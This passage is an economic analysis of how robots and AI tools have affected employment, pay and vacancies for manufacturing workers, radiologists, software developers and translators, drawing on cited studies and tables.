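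Workers who already had factory jobs were more likely to stay at their plant in districts with more robots. Over half of the fall in manufacturing employment came from young people not entering the industry, just as dial telephones mainly removed a first job for young women. Young people in these districts also became more likely to have a degree and less likely to have completed an apprenticeship.

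Dauth and colleagues followed about 720,000 manufacturing workers for 20 years to study pay. They compared workers in industries that added many robots (26 per thousand workers) with those in industries that added few (5.5 per thousand).

| Where the worker earned it | Difference in earnings over 20 years, as a share of one year's starting pay |
|---|---|
| Original plant | +43% |
| Other manufacturing employers | −37% |
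| Service sector | −15% |
| Total | −9% |

The total is too small to distinguish from zero. Dauth and colleagues conclude that workers who stayed gained from both longer employment and higher wages, but the earnings figures mostly reflect longer employment. Workers in industries with more robots spent 171 more days at their original plant, and at their starting pay those days alone would be worth 47 per cent of a year's earnings. The better evidence for higher wages is that people who stayed tended to move into occupations that usually pay more.

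The averages also obscure differences between occupations. Machine operators in industries with more robots lost about 41 per cent of a year's pay over the two decades, while managers and engineers may have gained slightly.

Unions may have reduced the effect. In districts with above-median union membership, each robot was associated with about a third of the manufacturing decline seen in other districts. Both estimates are imprecise, and the two groups of districts may differ in other ways.

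### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Machines and years | Level | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Robots, 1990–2007 | US local areas | Down 0.39 points per robot per thousand workers |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Robots, 1990–2007 | Whole US, from a model | Down 0.2 points |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Robots, 2010–2015 | French adopters | Up 5–11% |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Robots, 2010–2015 | French manufacturing | Down 1–4% |
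| Aghion and colleagues | Modern equipment, 1995–2017 | French plants, firms, industries and local areas | Up, but for industries only where they face imports |
| Dauth and colleagues | Robots, 1994–2014 | German local areas | No clear change |

The results for French adopters and for French manufacturing as a whole differ because they measure different levels of aggregation, since both use the same firms and years. The local and national US figures also differ because of the level of aggregation, but the national figure depends on the model too.

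Method explains little of the difference between the US and German results, because Dauth and colleagues copied the US approach. The choice of years explains some of it. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extend their data to 2014, the estimated loss in the local employment rate shrinks from 0.39 to 0.25 percentage points, although the wage loss grows to 1.1 per cent. The rest is probably a real difference between the countries. Service employment fell in US areas with many robots but seems to have risen in similar German areas. Germany's car exports may also have helped.

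The two French studies are harder to reconcile because their results differ even for whole industries. The most likely reason is that they measure different types of machine. In the US data, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that robots reduced employment but other equipment and computers did not, so a measure that combines all modern equipment should show better results for workers than one of robots alone. The methods could matter too. Aghion and colleagues try to isolate the causal effect using productivity changes at foreign suppliers, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues compare firms that chose to buy robots with firms that did not. That comparison probably makes robots look better for adopters than they are, so it can't explain why Acemoglu and colleagues find worse results for whole industries.

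## Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research helped found modern AI, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, as Chicago Booth Review recounts. Ten years later, American hospitals can't find enough radiologists.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, says Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images was within his expertise, but his advice about training radiologists wasn't. The advice follows from the prediction only if reading images is most of a radiologist's job and doctors won't order many more scans. In 2025 Hinton said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting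 AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most images together.

### Employment, pay and vacancies

The American College of Radiology (ACR) and AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* report different US headcounts, probably because they define a practising radiologist differently. The pay figure comes from Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

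| US measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, ACR | 2014–2023 | +17.3% |
| Radiologists, AuntMinnie | 2010–2025 | +12% |
| Training positions, AuntMinnie | 2010–2025 | +33% |
| Average pay, Mousa | 2015–2025 | +48%, to $520,000 |

The number of radiologists per 100,000 people has hardly changed, at 11.1 to 11.5. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts average pay in 2025 higher, at $571,000. Consumer prices rose by about 36 per cent over the decade in the table, so a 48 per cent rise in pay is about 9 per cent after inflation. Vacancy rates were at a record high in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

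The shortage is worse in the UK. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32 per cent. Demand for complex imaging grew by 9 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while the workforce grew by 4.3 per cent.

Hinton's advice was clearly bad, but headcounts are weak evidence of whether AI has reduced the need for radiologists. When hospitals can't fill their vacancies, the number of radiologists depends on how many people have finished training and how many have left. Training takes at least five years after medical school, and the share of US radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022. If AI had cut the need for radiologists by a tenth, employment might be the same and hospitals would have fewer vacancies. By the Royal College's measure, the UK's need could fall by almost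 a third before any consultant was surplus.

### The parts of the job that AI does

The ACR lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. They spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs, sharpen images and help draft reports. Most diagnostic models detect a single finding in one type of image, according to Mousa, so it would take dozens of them to cover a radiologist's daily work. About 60 per cent of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans.

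Newer systems draft the whole report. Aidoc's First Read interprets an image and writes the text for a radiologist to check. The FDA gave the chest X-ray version a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but isn't approval (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Aidoc has since released a study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, but the product was still investigational in late November (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026).

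Radiologists still check findings against the patient's history, judge how urgent they are, discuss them with other doctors and sign the report. A 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that staff radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, reviewed other doctors' orders and taught.

That figure is old and probably too low for radiologists who work from home. In AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, 49 per cent of openings at groups owned by private equity firms were fully remote, compared with 13 per cent at hospital systems. If AI cuts reading time by 27 per cent, it saves about 10 per cent of the day for a radiologist who spends 36 per cent of it reading, and 24 per cent for one who spends 90 per cent of it reading.

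### Effects on speed and accuracy

The 27 per cent figure comes from a pooled analysis of earlier studies, which also found that AI raised sensitivity (the share of real cases that readers catch) by 12 per cent. Results from everyday practice are less impressive.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at a US hospital system that introduced an AI detection tool between 2019 and 2022. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis barely changed, from 3.57 hours to 3.72. Death rates were roughly flat, and radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10 per cent of scans both before and after. They initially rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the AI flagged, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was reliable, or stopped checking it as carefully.

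The number of these scans that each radiologist read per month almost doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that AI may have improved the workflow, but concede that changes in staffing or scan volumes could also explain the increase. That alternative looks stronger than their summary implies. They report a 16 per cent rise in volume, but that figure compares the total for about seven years before AI with the total for at most five years after it. Per month, volume rose by roughly 70 per cent, so much of the increase may just reflect more scans for a similar number of radiologists. The tool also did little to put urgent cases first, because for the typical radiologist 99.7 per cent of its alerts arrived after the scan was open.

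AI can also add work. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that someone has to investigate every detection to decide whether it is real. In the Royal College's census, one department in five said AI had reduced its workload.

Software for mammograms had the same problem two decades ago. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 screening mammograms at 43 US clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted computer-aided detection, doctors ordered 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancer. Today's models are far better, but Mousa reports that accuracy can still drop by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model on its own scans instead of the developer's test data.

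### Whether scans became cheaper

The demand argument can explain the growth in imaging only if someone who decides whether to have a scan notices a lower price. Insured patients rarely pay the full price, and the doctors who order scans don't pay it either. Faster reading also doesn't lower the fee when an insurer sets it.

Fees did fall in real terms in Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people. Radiology payments per patient rose by 4 per cent between 2005 and 2021 but fell by 25 per cent after inflation, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Report Finds Substantial Decrease in Radiologist Reimbursement*. Because these figures are per patient rather than per scan, they do not directly measure the price. Reed Smith's *Budget neutrality drives relentless Medicare physician fee schedule reimbursement declines* attributes the decline to a rule that requires Medicare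 to offset higher fees for some services with cuts to others. The decline therefore had little to do with cheaper reading of scans. Lower fees also give practices less reason to offer scans.

Patients in England pay nothing for National Health Service scans, so the price can't fall, but they do have to wait. A record 1.92 million people were waiting for diagnostic tests in 2026, including 394,913 for an MRI scan, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *1.92M patients waiting for NHS diagnostic tests in England*. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026) counts 442,150 MRI scans in March 2025, so the MRI queue equals nearly a month of scans. Reading scans faster would shorten the queue only if hospitals could also perform more of them. In the US, the ACR warns that shortages of technologists, who operate the scanners, increasingly limit capacity.

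### What happened when hospitals gave up film

Shorter waits can raise demand for scans, as lower prices can. The best evidence comes from the years around 2000, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, Mousa reports, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for X-rays and 98 per cent for CT within a year. With digitisation, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 to 38 hours for patients sent home from emergency departments. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 per cent. Each visit to a doctor led to more scans, while the number of visits did not rise correspondingly. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional trauma cases, became a common choice.

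Mousa concludes that demand was elastic. Her figures don't quite establish that, even if the shorter wait caused the entire increase. Halving the wait would then have raised volume by 60 per cent, which implies an elasticity with respect to waiting time of

ln 1.6 / ln 2 ≈ 0.68

Employment grows, though, only if volume grows faster than productivity. A 60 per cent increase in volume would more than offset a 27 per cent productivity gain on X-rays, but not a 98 per cent gain on CT. CT use probably grew faster than average, so it may also have outpaced productivity. The productivity figures come from one Canadian hospital and the volumes from the whole US, so any precise comparison is unreliable.

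Other factors also raised imaging volume. Scanners became faster and found new uses, some of which would have spread even if reports had still taken three days. Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology* adds defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits, and more ordering by staff who aren't physicians. Ageing also raises volume, but slowly. The ACR's research institute expects US imaging to grow by between 17 per cent (MRI) and 25 per cent (CT) by 2055, less than 1 per cent a year. UK demand for complex imaging rose 9 per cent in a single year, much too fast for ageing to be the main cause.

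AI is also unlikely to have caused the recent growth. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, lung-clot scans rose from about 300 a month in 2013 to 900 in 2020, but the AI tool arrived only in August 2019. The tool didn't shorten the time to diagnosis, so doctors had no obvious reason to order more scans because of it.

### Other reasons why hospitals still need radiologists

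Licensing is one reason hospitals still need radiologists. The FDA requires a licensed physician to read the scan and sign the report when a hospital uses an assistive tool. A tool that works alone has to meet a much higher standard, including rejecting any image it can't read reliably. Liability is another reason. Mousa notes that diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts and that many insurers exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. A hospital that let software sign reports would have to bear that risk itself.

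Payment rules also slow adoption, since most AI applications earn a practice no additional fee, according to the ACR. Mammography shows how much payment can matter. Medicare began paying an extra $7 per screening mammogram for computer-aided detection in 2001, and by 2010 clinicians were using it for about 74 per cent of US mammograms despite its poor results.

These rules can explain why AI hasn't removed jobs, but not why hospitals want more radiologists every year. That demand keeps growing only if the number of scans keeps growing and each scan still needs some of a radiologist's time. The limited number of training places helps explain why much of the demand leads to vacancies and higher pay instead of more employment. In the UK, lack of money also limits hiring. The Royal College found that 38 per cent of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, twice as many as the year before,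 even though the country spent £362 million on outsourcing, overtime and temporary staff.

All of these explanations fit the figures so far, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Licensing and liability | Hiring slows for the types of scan that AI may legally report alone, but not for others |
| Payment rules | Use of AI jumps once insurers pay for it |
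| Too few training places | Vacancies and pay growth fall as larger classes qualify, even where AI has changed little |
| AI does only part of the job | Radiologists read for fewer hours and spend more on their other work |
| Elastic demand | Doctors order more scans where AI has shortened waits than at similar hospitals without it |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered introduction of their tool to estimate its causal effects. If they also compared how many scans doctors ordered at each site, they could test the last row directly.

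### AI that reads without a radiologist

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced EU certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. About 97 per cent of screening mammograms are normal, and European programmes usually have two radiologists read each one. If the software's performance at a site drifts outside set limits, it returns that site's mammograms to radiologists. Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt the software immediately. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the company's main study tested a different way of using it.

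Cheaper reading is also least likely to create work in screening. Health authorities decide which women to invite and how often, so demand hardly responds to the cost of a reading. If AI reported half of all mammograms without a radiologist, radiologists would have half as many to read unless governments widened the age range for screening, as some European programmes are doing. Because radiologists are currently in short supply, many of those displaced could move to CT and MRI.

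Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues that AI isn't ready for this. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) described replacement as something the hospitals could do soon but had not begun.

Morton reports in *What effect will AI have on the radiologist workforce?* that Langlotz and colleagues at Stanford forecast that AI could cut radiologists' hours by up to 49 per cent within five years. Most of the saving would come from AI drafting reports and reading some X-rays and mammograms without a radiologist. They still think job losses are unlikely, because the amount of imaging keeps growing and the workforce doesn't grow much.

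If the 49 per cent applies to today's number of scans, volume would have to grow by 14 per cent a year, almost doubling in five years, to fill the same hours. At the 9 per cent a year that the UK recorded for complex imaging, volume would grow by 54 per cent over five years and total hours would fall by about a fifth. The UK could absorb even that fall because its shortage of radiologists is larger, but a country that started with enough radiologists could not.

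## Software developers

If cheaper AI work creates professional jobs anywhere, it should do so in software. A company that wants a program usually knows what the developers will cost and can decide whether the program is worth it, whereas a patient rarely sees the price of a scan. Developers also use AI more than almost anyone. In early 2025, computer and mathematical occupations made up only 3.4 per cent of US workers but accounted for over a third of the requests people made to Claude, according to *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve study (Crane and Soto, 2026).

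### Programs that cost too much to write

Demand for software may be elastic because companies have long lists of programs they would like but can't justify paying for. Suppose a bus company could save $40,000 with a program that plans its drivers' shifts. Two developers would need three months to write it, which costs about $68,000 at median US pay, so the company keeps its spreadsheet. If AI halves the work, the program costs $34,000 and the company orders it, which creates three months of paid work for one developer.

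But these programs are worth less to their buyers than existing ones, or someone would have written them sooner. A headline in The Irish Times' *AI is turning everything into a software project* (2026) includes the phrase "whether worthwhile or not". As with cloth, demand stays elastic only while many more uses are worth just under the current price.

In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) reports that US software output per developer rose by 150 per cent between 2003 and 2025, after adjusting for prices. Total output rose even faster, so employment grew. Since 2022, output per developer has grown by 6.0 per cent a year, up from 3.9 per cent before, while total output has grown by about 9.3 per cent a year. Bessen sees no reason why a further 50 per cent gain from AI would affect employment differently from earlier gains due to cloud computing or open-source code.

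If cheaper software caused all the growth in output, these growth rates imply an elasticity of roughly 1.5 in the one-input model. But companies would have bought more software anyway as the economy grew and more products came to contain computers. If that accounts for more than about 3 of the 9.3 percentage points of output growth, the elasticity is below 1. Bessen's figures show that demand for software grew fast enough to explain the growth in jobs, but not how much of that demand growth was a response to price.

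### One company that doubled its output of code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before adding it. The company paid for as much AI as its developers wanted to use.

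The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He et al. estimate a gain of about 46 per cent when they compare each developer before and after adopting AI with coworkers in the same months. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. Some of it could still be due to AI, such as through better models or automated reviewers, but the data can't show how much.

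Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, which is still small next to the median US developer's pay of about $11,300 a month. At that pay, labour cost roughly $535 per pull request in early 2025. By April 2026, labour and the AI tool together cost about $275 per pull request, or half as much. If AI accounts for only the 46 per cent gain in pull requests per developer, it reduced the cost of each one by about a quarter. These calculations treat pull requests as a developer's entire output, so they overstate the saving if design and meetings take as long as before.

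The company did not respond by cutting developers. Its total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while pull requests per active developer rose 2.1-fold, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by nearly half. Some of them were managers who had written little code before. The demand argument predicts this growth, but this is one firm, and it may have won customers from competitors, as the French manufacturers with robots did.

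Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of reviewers grew by half, but each still had twice as many pull requests to check. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and commented on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. AI reviewers covered 84 per cent, up from 19 per cent. The lack of extra reversals suggests that quality did not collapse, but a count of reversals misses faults that surface later or make a program harder to change.

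### From code to users

Customers buy finished software, so the demand argument depends on how much of it the extra code turns into. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

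The effects are largest for developers who use all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside them, and agents that work alone on a task.

| Stage | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 |

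Some of the drop between the first two rows reflects wordy AI code. The later drops are harder to explain that way, and Demirer and colleagues attribute them to people still having to decide what to build, check that the parts work together and prepare a version for release.

They fit a model in which people at each stage turn the previous stage's output into something more finished. The best fit has a substitution elasticity of 0.25 between that output and human effort, so the two go together in nearly fixed proportions. If a stage receives x times as much material and people there work no more than before, its output grows by a factor of

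g = (0.75 · x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where 0.75 is the weight on the material and the power −3 comes from (σ − 1)/σ. However large x becomes, g can't exceed 1.59. Applying the formula at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9 per cent. That is close to what happened with autocomplete, which raised lines of code by 228 per cent and releases by 10 per cent. Agents raise releases further because they also help at the later stages.

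Under the Hicks–Marshall condition, a cheaper machine raises employment if the elasticity of demand for the product, ε, is greater than the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0.25, almost any product would meet that condition. But bottlenecks also limit how much cheaper a finished program becomes, so demand grows less. The figure of 0.25 comes from autocomplete alone, so it is a poor guide to developers' prospects once agents can also review and release code.

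Demirer and colleagues then looked at software released to the public. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions more than doubled from 2023, to about 13,000 a month. New Android apps recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000, still half the number in mid-2020.

Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads, or for iPhone apps the ratings, that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals were flat or falling in all three stores, even as the number of apps grew. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent.

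App stores are a poor place to test whether demand responds to price, so this apparent saturation may be misleading. Many apps were already free, so cheaper development doesn't lower their price, and users have limited time to spend on their phones. The new apps may also be bad, or good but hard to find. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart.

Most developers don't write apps for the public. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* reports that only 10 per cent of US software developers work for software publishers. Another 29 per cent work in computer systems design, which includes firms that write software under contract, and many of the rest work for banks, manufacturers and other companies that use software. The bus company's shift planner, for example, would never appear in an app store. If large unmet demand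 for software exists, much of it is probably for internal programs like this, which the study doesn't cover.

### Employment, vacancies and pay

The number of American software developers is still rising. Bessen puts it at a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a lower figure of 1,717,800 for 2025, probably because it defines the occupation differently. That is 1.4 per cent more than the 1,693,800 that O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* lists for 2024. The Bureau has lowered its ten-year growth projection from 16 per cent to 10 per cent, which is still more than three times the average for all occupations.

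Job titles make these counts hard to interpret. US statistics separate "software developers", who design programs, from "computer programmers", who mostly write code that others have specified. Fortune (2025) reported that programmer jobs fell by 27.5 per cent, to about half their peak in the early 2000s, while Slashdot put the fall for developers at 0.3 per cent. The difference is consistent with AI displacing people who only write code, but employers may also have started calling programmers developers.

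Crane and Soto avoid this problem by combining every occupation in which programming is an important skill, from web developers to database administrators, into a group they call "coders". This group made up 3.7 per cent of US employment in 2022, or nearly 6 million people. It grew by 4.9 per cent a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1 per cent a year since. At that rate, it gained roughly 200,000 people over the period in which Bessen counts 400,000 more software developers. If both figures are right, the other coding occupations shrank, or many of their members changed titles.

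The slowdown in coder employment growth poses a problem for the demand argument. Bessen finds that productivity growth sped up after 2022, so if the elasticity of demand (ε) were above 1 and nothing else had changed, employment growth should have sped up too.

Vacancies are well below their pre-pandemic level, even though the number of jobs has kept growing. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, tracks advertised jobs in many countries. *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in Canada* and *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in Germany*, both from FRED Trends, give its figures up to August 2025. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) measures actual hiring from records of job changes.

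| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised software jobs, US (Indeed Hiring Lab) | February 2020 to June 2026 | −27.5% |
| Advertised software jobs, Canada (FRED Trends) | February 2020 to August 2025 | −21% |
| Advertised software jobs, Germany (FRED Trends) | February 2020 to August 2025 | −40% |
| Software engineers hired per year, US (Rachitsky) | 2022 peak to year ending April 2026 | −53%, to 113,000 |

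Employment can grow while hiring halves if fewer people leave. In CIO Dive, Hiring Lab economist Laura Ullrich describes tech as a "low-hire, some-fire" sector. Such a market is hardest on people who don't yet have a tech job. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20 per cent fall in employment of young US developers, part of a wider gap between young and older workers in exposed occupations. Senior roles made up 71 per cent of the increase in US advertised jobs between May 2025 and May 2026.

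Junior developers don't seem to gain much less from AI than senior ones. A study of one company by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised pull requests by 27 per cent among developers below senior level and by 42 per cent among senior engineers, a difference that could be due to chance. If firms favour senior developers, a better explanation may be that reviewing code was the company's bottleneck, and firms prefer experienced people for that work.

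Median pay for US software developers rose 2.2 per cent in the year to May 2025, slightly less than inflation, from $133,080 (the Bureau's figure, as given in Career Girls' *Software Developer*) to $135,980. Advertised pay was volatile but trending up at the end of 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). If employers urgently needed more developers, as hospitals need radiologists, pay would probably have risen faster.

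### Why hiring fell after 2022

AI can't explain the start of the fall. Hiring Lab notes that vacancies in AI-exposed occupations were already declining before ChatGPT's release, and employers weren't dismissing developers because of the autocomplete tools available in mid-2022. Two other causes fit the timing better.

One likely cause of the fall in software vacancies is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) found that software had the biggest boom and bust of any field on Indeed, and was the only one where vacancies more than doubled in 2022. Ullrich also blames part of the later weakness on overstaffing. The other likely cause is interest rates, which the Federal Reserve raised from almost zero in early 2022 to over 5 per cent in 2023. Software can take years to earn back what it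 costs to build, so fewer projects are worthwhile when borrowing is expensive. Start-ups that depend on investors' money are especially affected.

A change in US tax law made developers more expensive at about the same time. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it all in the year they paid them. A start-up that spent its entire $1 million in revenue on developers would have made no profit, but it could have deducted only $100,000 in the first year and would have owed $189,000 in tax on the other $900,000, at the 21 per cent rate. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

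This rule must have hurt some small companies, but it can't be the main reason for the fall in vacancies, because Germany had no such rule and its vacancies fell further. Poleg's *Software job postings across countries* shows that software vacancies in August 2026 were still below their 2020 level in most of the six countries he tracks, though not in Australia. Overhiring and higher interest rates affected many countries.

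Offshoring is harder to assess. Vacancies fell in several rich countries at once, which could mean that employers moved work to cheaper places such as India or eastern Europe, or that they needed fewer developers. The tax rule discouraged offshoring, since companies had to deduct the cost of research done abroad over fifteen years. We would need hiring data from the countries that receive the work to separate the two explanations.

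Crane and Soto tried to remove such causes from their estimate. For each industry, they calculated how many coders there would be if coder employment had grown at the same rate as employment of everyone else. If banks cut 5 per cent of all other staff, for example, they assumed that banks would also cut 5 per cent of coders. Coder employment grew 3.9 percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT than before, or about 3 points more slowly with this adjustment. So employment trends in the industries that employ coders explain only about a quarter of the slowdown.

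The method controls for causes that affect a whole industry equally. Crane and Soto list tax changes among these, but the research tax rule raised the cost of a firm's developers without changing the cost of its accountants. Offshoring and overhiring can also affect developers more than their colleagues. The 3 points therefore include the effects of causes other than AI.

The estimate also leaves out part of AI's possible effect on jobs. If cheaper software helps an industry grow and hire, the method counts that growth as an industry trend and subtracts it. The estimate is therefore closer to displacement alone than to displacement minus the scale effect.

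The Decoder also reports that the gap between actual and expected coder employment opened only in mid-2024, long after vacancies had collapsed. Most likely, the end of the pandemic boom and higher interest rates caused the collapse in 2022 and 2023, and AI, or managers' expectations of it, has held back hiring since 2024.

### Is the recovery about software or about AI?

Vacancies then began to recover. Advertised US software jobs rose by almost 15 per cent between February 2025 and June 2026, while all advertised jobs fell by 7 per cent. Anthropic introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and Hiring Lab calls the timing "a coincidence that cannot be ignored". Supporters of the demand argument can say that software became much cheaper at that point and companies began to want more of it. But the tax deduction also returned during this period, and vacancies had fallen so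 far that some rebound was likely in any case.

Companies may also be hiring developers to build AI. Those jobs would result from heavy investment in AI rather than from cheaper software, and they could disappear if the investment stopped.

Advertised software jobs rose by 14 per cent in the year to April, according to Fortune (2026). Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 per cent of the US increase between May 2025 and May 2026, so without them advertised jobs would have risen by roughly 9 per cent. Fortune also reports that over 47 per cent of software adverts mention AI, but many of these probably just ask for people who can use AI tools. Titles are a rough guide too, since an "AI engineer" may be adding a chatbot to an insurer's website, and someone who writes ordinary networking code for an AI data centre has no AI in the title.

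AI companies' hiring therefore seems to explain a substantial part of the recovery, but not most of it. Hiring Lab also found that vacancies rebounded more in other AI-exposed occupations, few of which involve building AI. Outside the US, software's share of advertised jobs rose in most of the large economies Hiring Lab examined, though not in Germany or France.

More recent figures are weaker. Rachitsky tracks more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, where engineering openings grew by 29 per cent in 2024 and 15 per cent in 2025, but by only 2.5 per cent in the year to November 2026. There were fewer openings in November than in March. Indeed's figures cover all kinds of employers and end earlier, so both sources may be right. Demand may also be moving from technology companies to the banks and manufacturers that use software. Crane and Soto's results fit that idea. Since ChatGPT's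 release, coder employment has been flat in the industries that employ the most coders for their size, but has kept growing by about 2 per cent a year elsewhere.

### Prices and the people behind the extra code

The demand argument depends on a fall in software prices, and the evidence for one is thin. The cost of writing code has clearly fallen. Bessen writes that better productivity has brought lower prices, but he doesn't say how much prices have fallen since 2022. His output figures also depend on official price indices, which rely on estimates of how much software improves each year. A company that pays the same subscription for a program with twice the features has in effect had a price cut, but only if it wanted the added features.

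A company that writes its own software, as the bus company would if it employed the developers itself, is both producer and buyer, so it keeps the whole saving and pass-through is complete. A contract firm has to lower its price before its clients benefit. The Decoder reports the sharpest slowdown in coder employment at contract firms. These firms sell developers' time more directly than anyone else, so they should be growing if prices are falling and demand is elastic. Perhaps they have kept their prices up. Or clients may now do the work themselves, a possibility raised in the title of *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026). In that case, the contract firms' loss is weak evidence about total demand for software.

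The amount of code and the number of programs have certainly grown. At the company that He et al. studied, the growth was enough to offset the labour saved. Use of public apps, which is what eventually pays developers, has not grown enough to do so. Nobody has measured whether growth in internal software offsets the labour saved.

Agents now write most of the extra code at companies that use them heavily. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as AI-written by April 2026, up from almost none two years earlier. The company still needed more people, because someone had to decide what to build, then check and release each additional change. So far, the extra output has still needed people, though fewer for each change.

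Checking code may not remain human work for long. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do take place. Many of those projects are hobbies where a fault does little harm, and a bank will be slower to give up human review. But if agents take over checking as well, the main bottleneck will be deciding what a program should do, and people other than developers can do that too. Product managers make many of these decisions at technology companies, and openings for them have grown by 56 per cent since the start of 2023, compared with 43 per cent for engineers.

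## Translators and freelance writers

Most people who use machine translation never involve a translator, whereas software companies still need people to check and release the code that AI writes. Google launched its free translation service in 2006, so translators have competed with cheap machine output for much longer than programmers or copywriters have.

### Google Translate and translators' jobs

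Llanos-Paredes and Frey, of Oxford, compared 695 local labour markets in the US after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. They used local interest in Google Translate to estimate how much people in each area used machine translation. The number of translators and interpreters grew more slowly where use grew faster. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a summary of the research, puts the effect at 0.7 percentage points less employment growth for each 1 per cent increase in use.

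Frey, in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, estimates that about 28,000 more translation jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. That is a lot for an occupation that had 73,900 US jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. The number of job adverts asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese also grew less in areas that used machine translation heavily.

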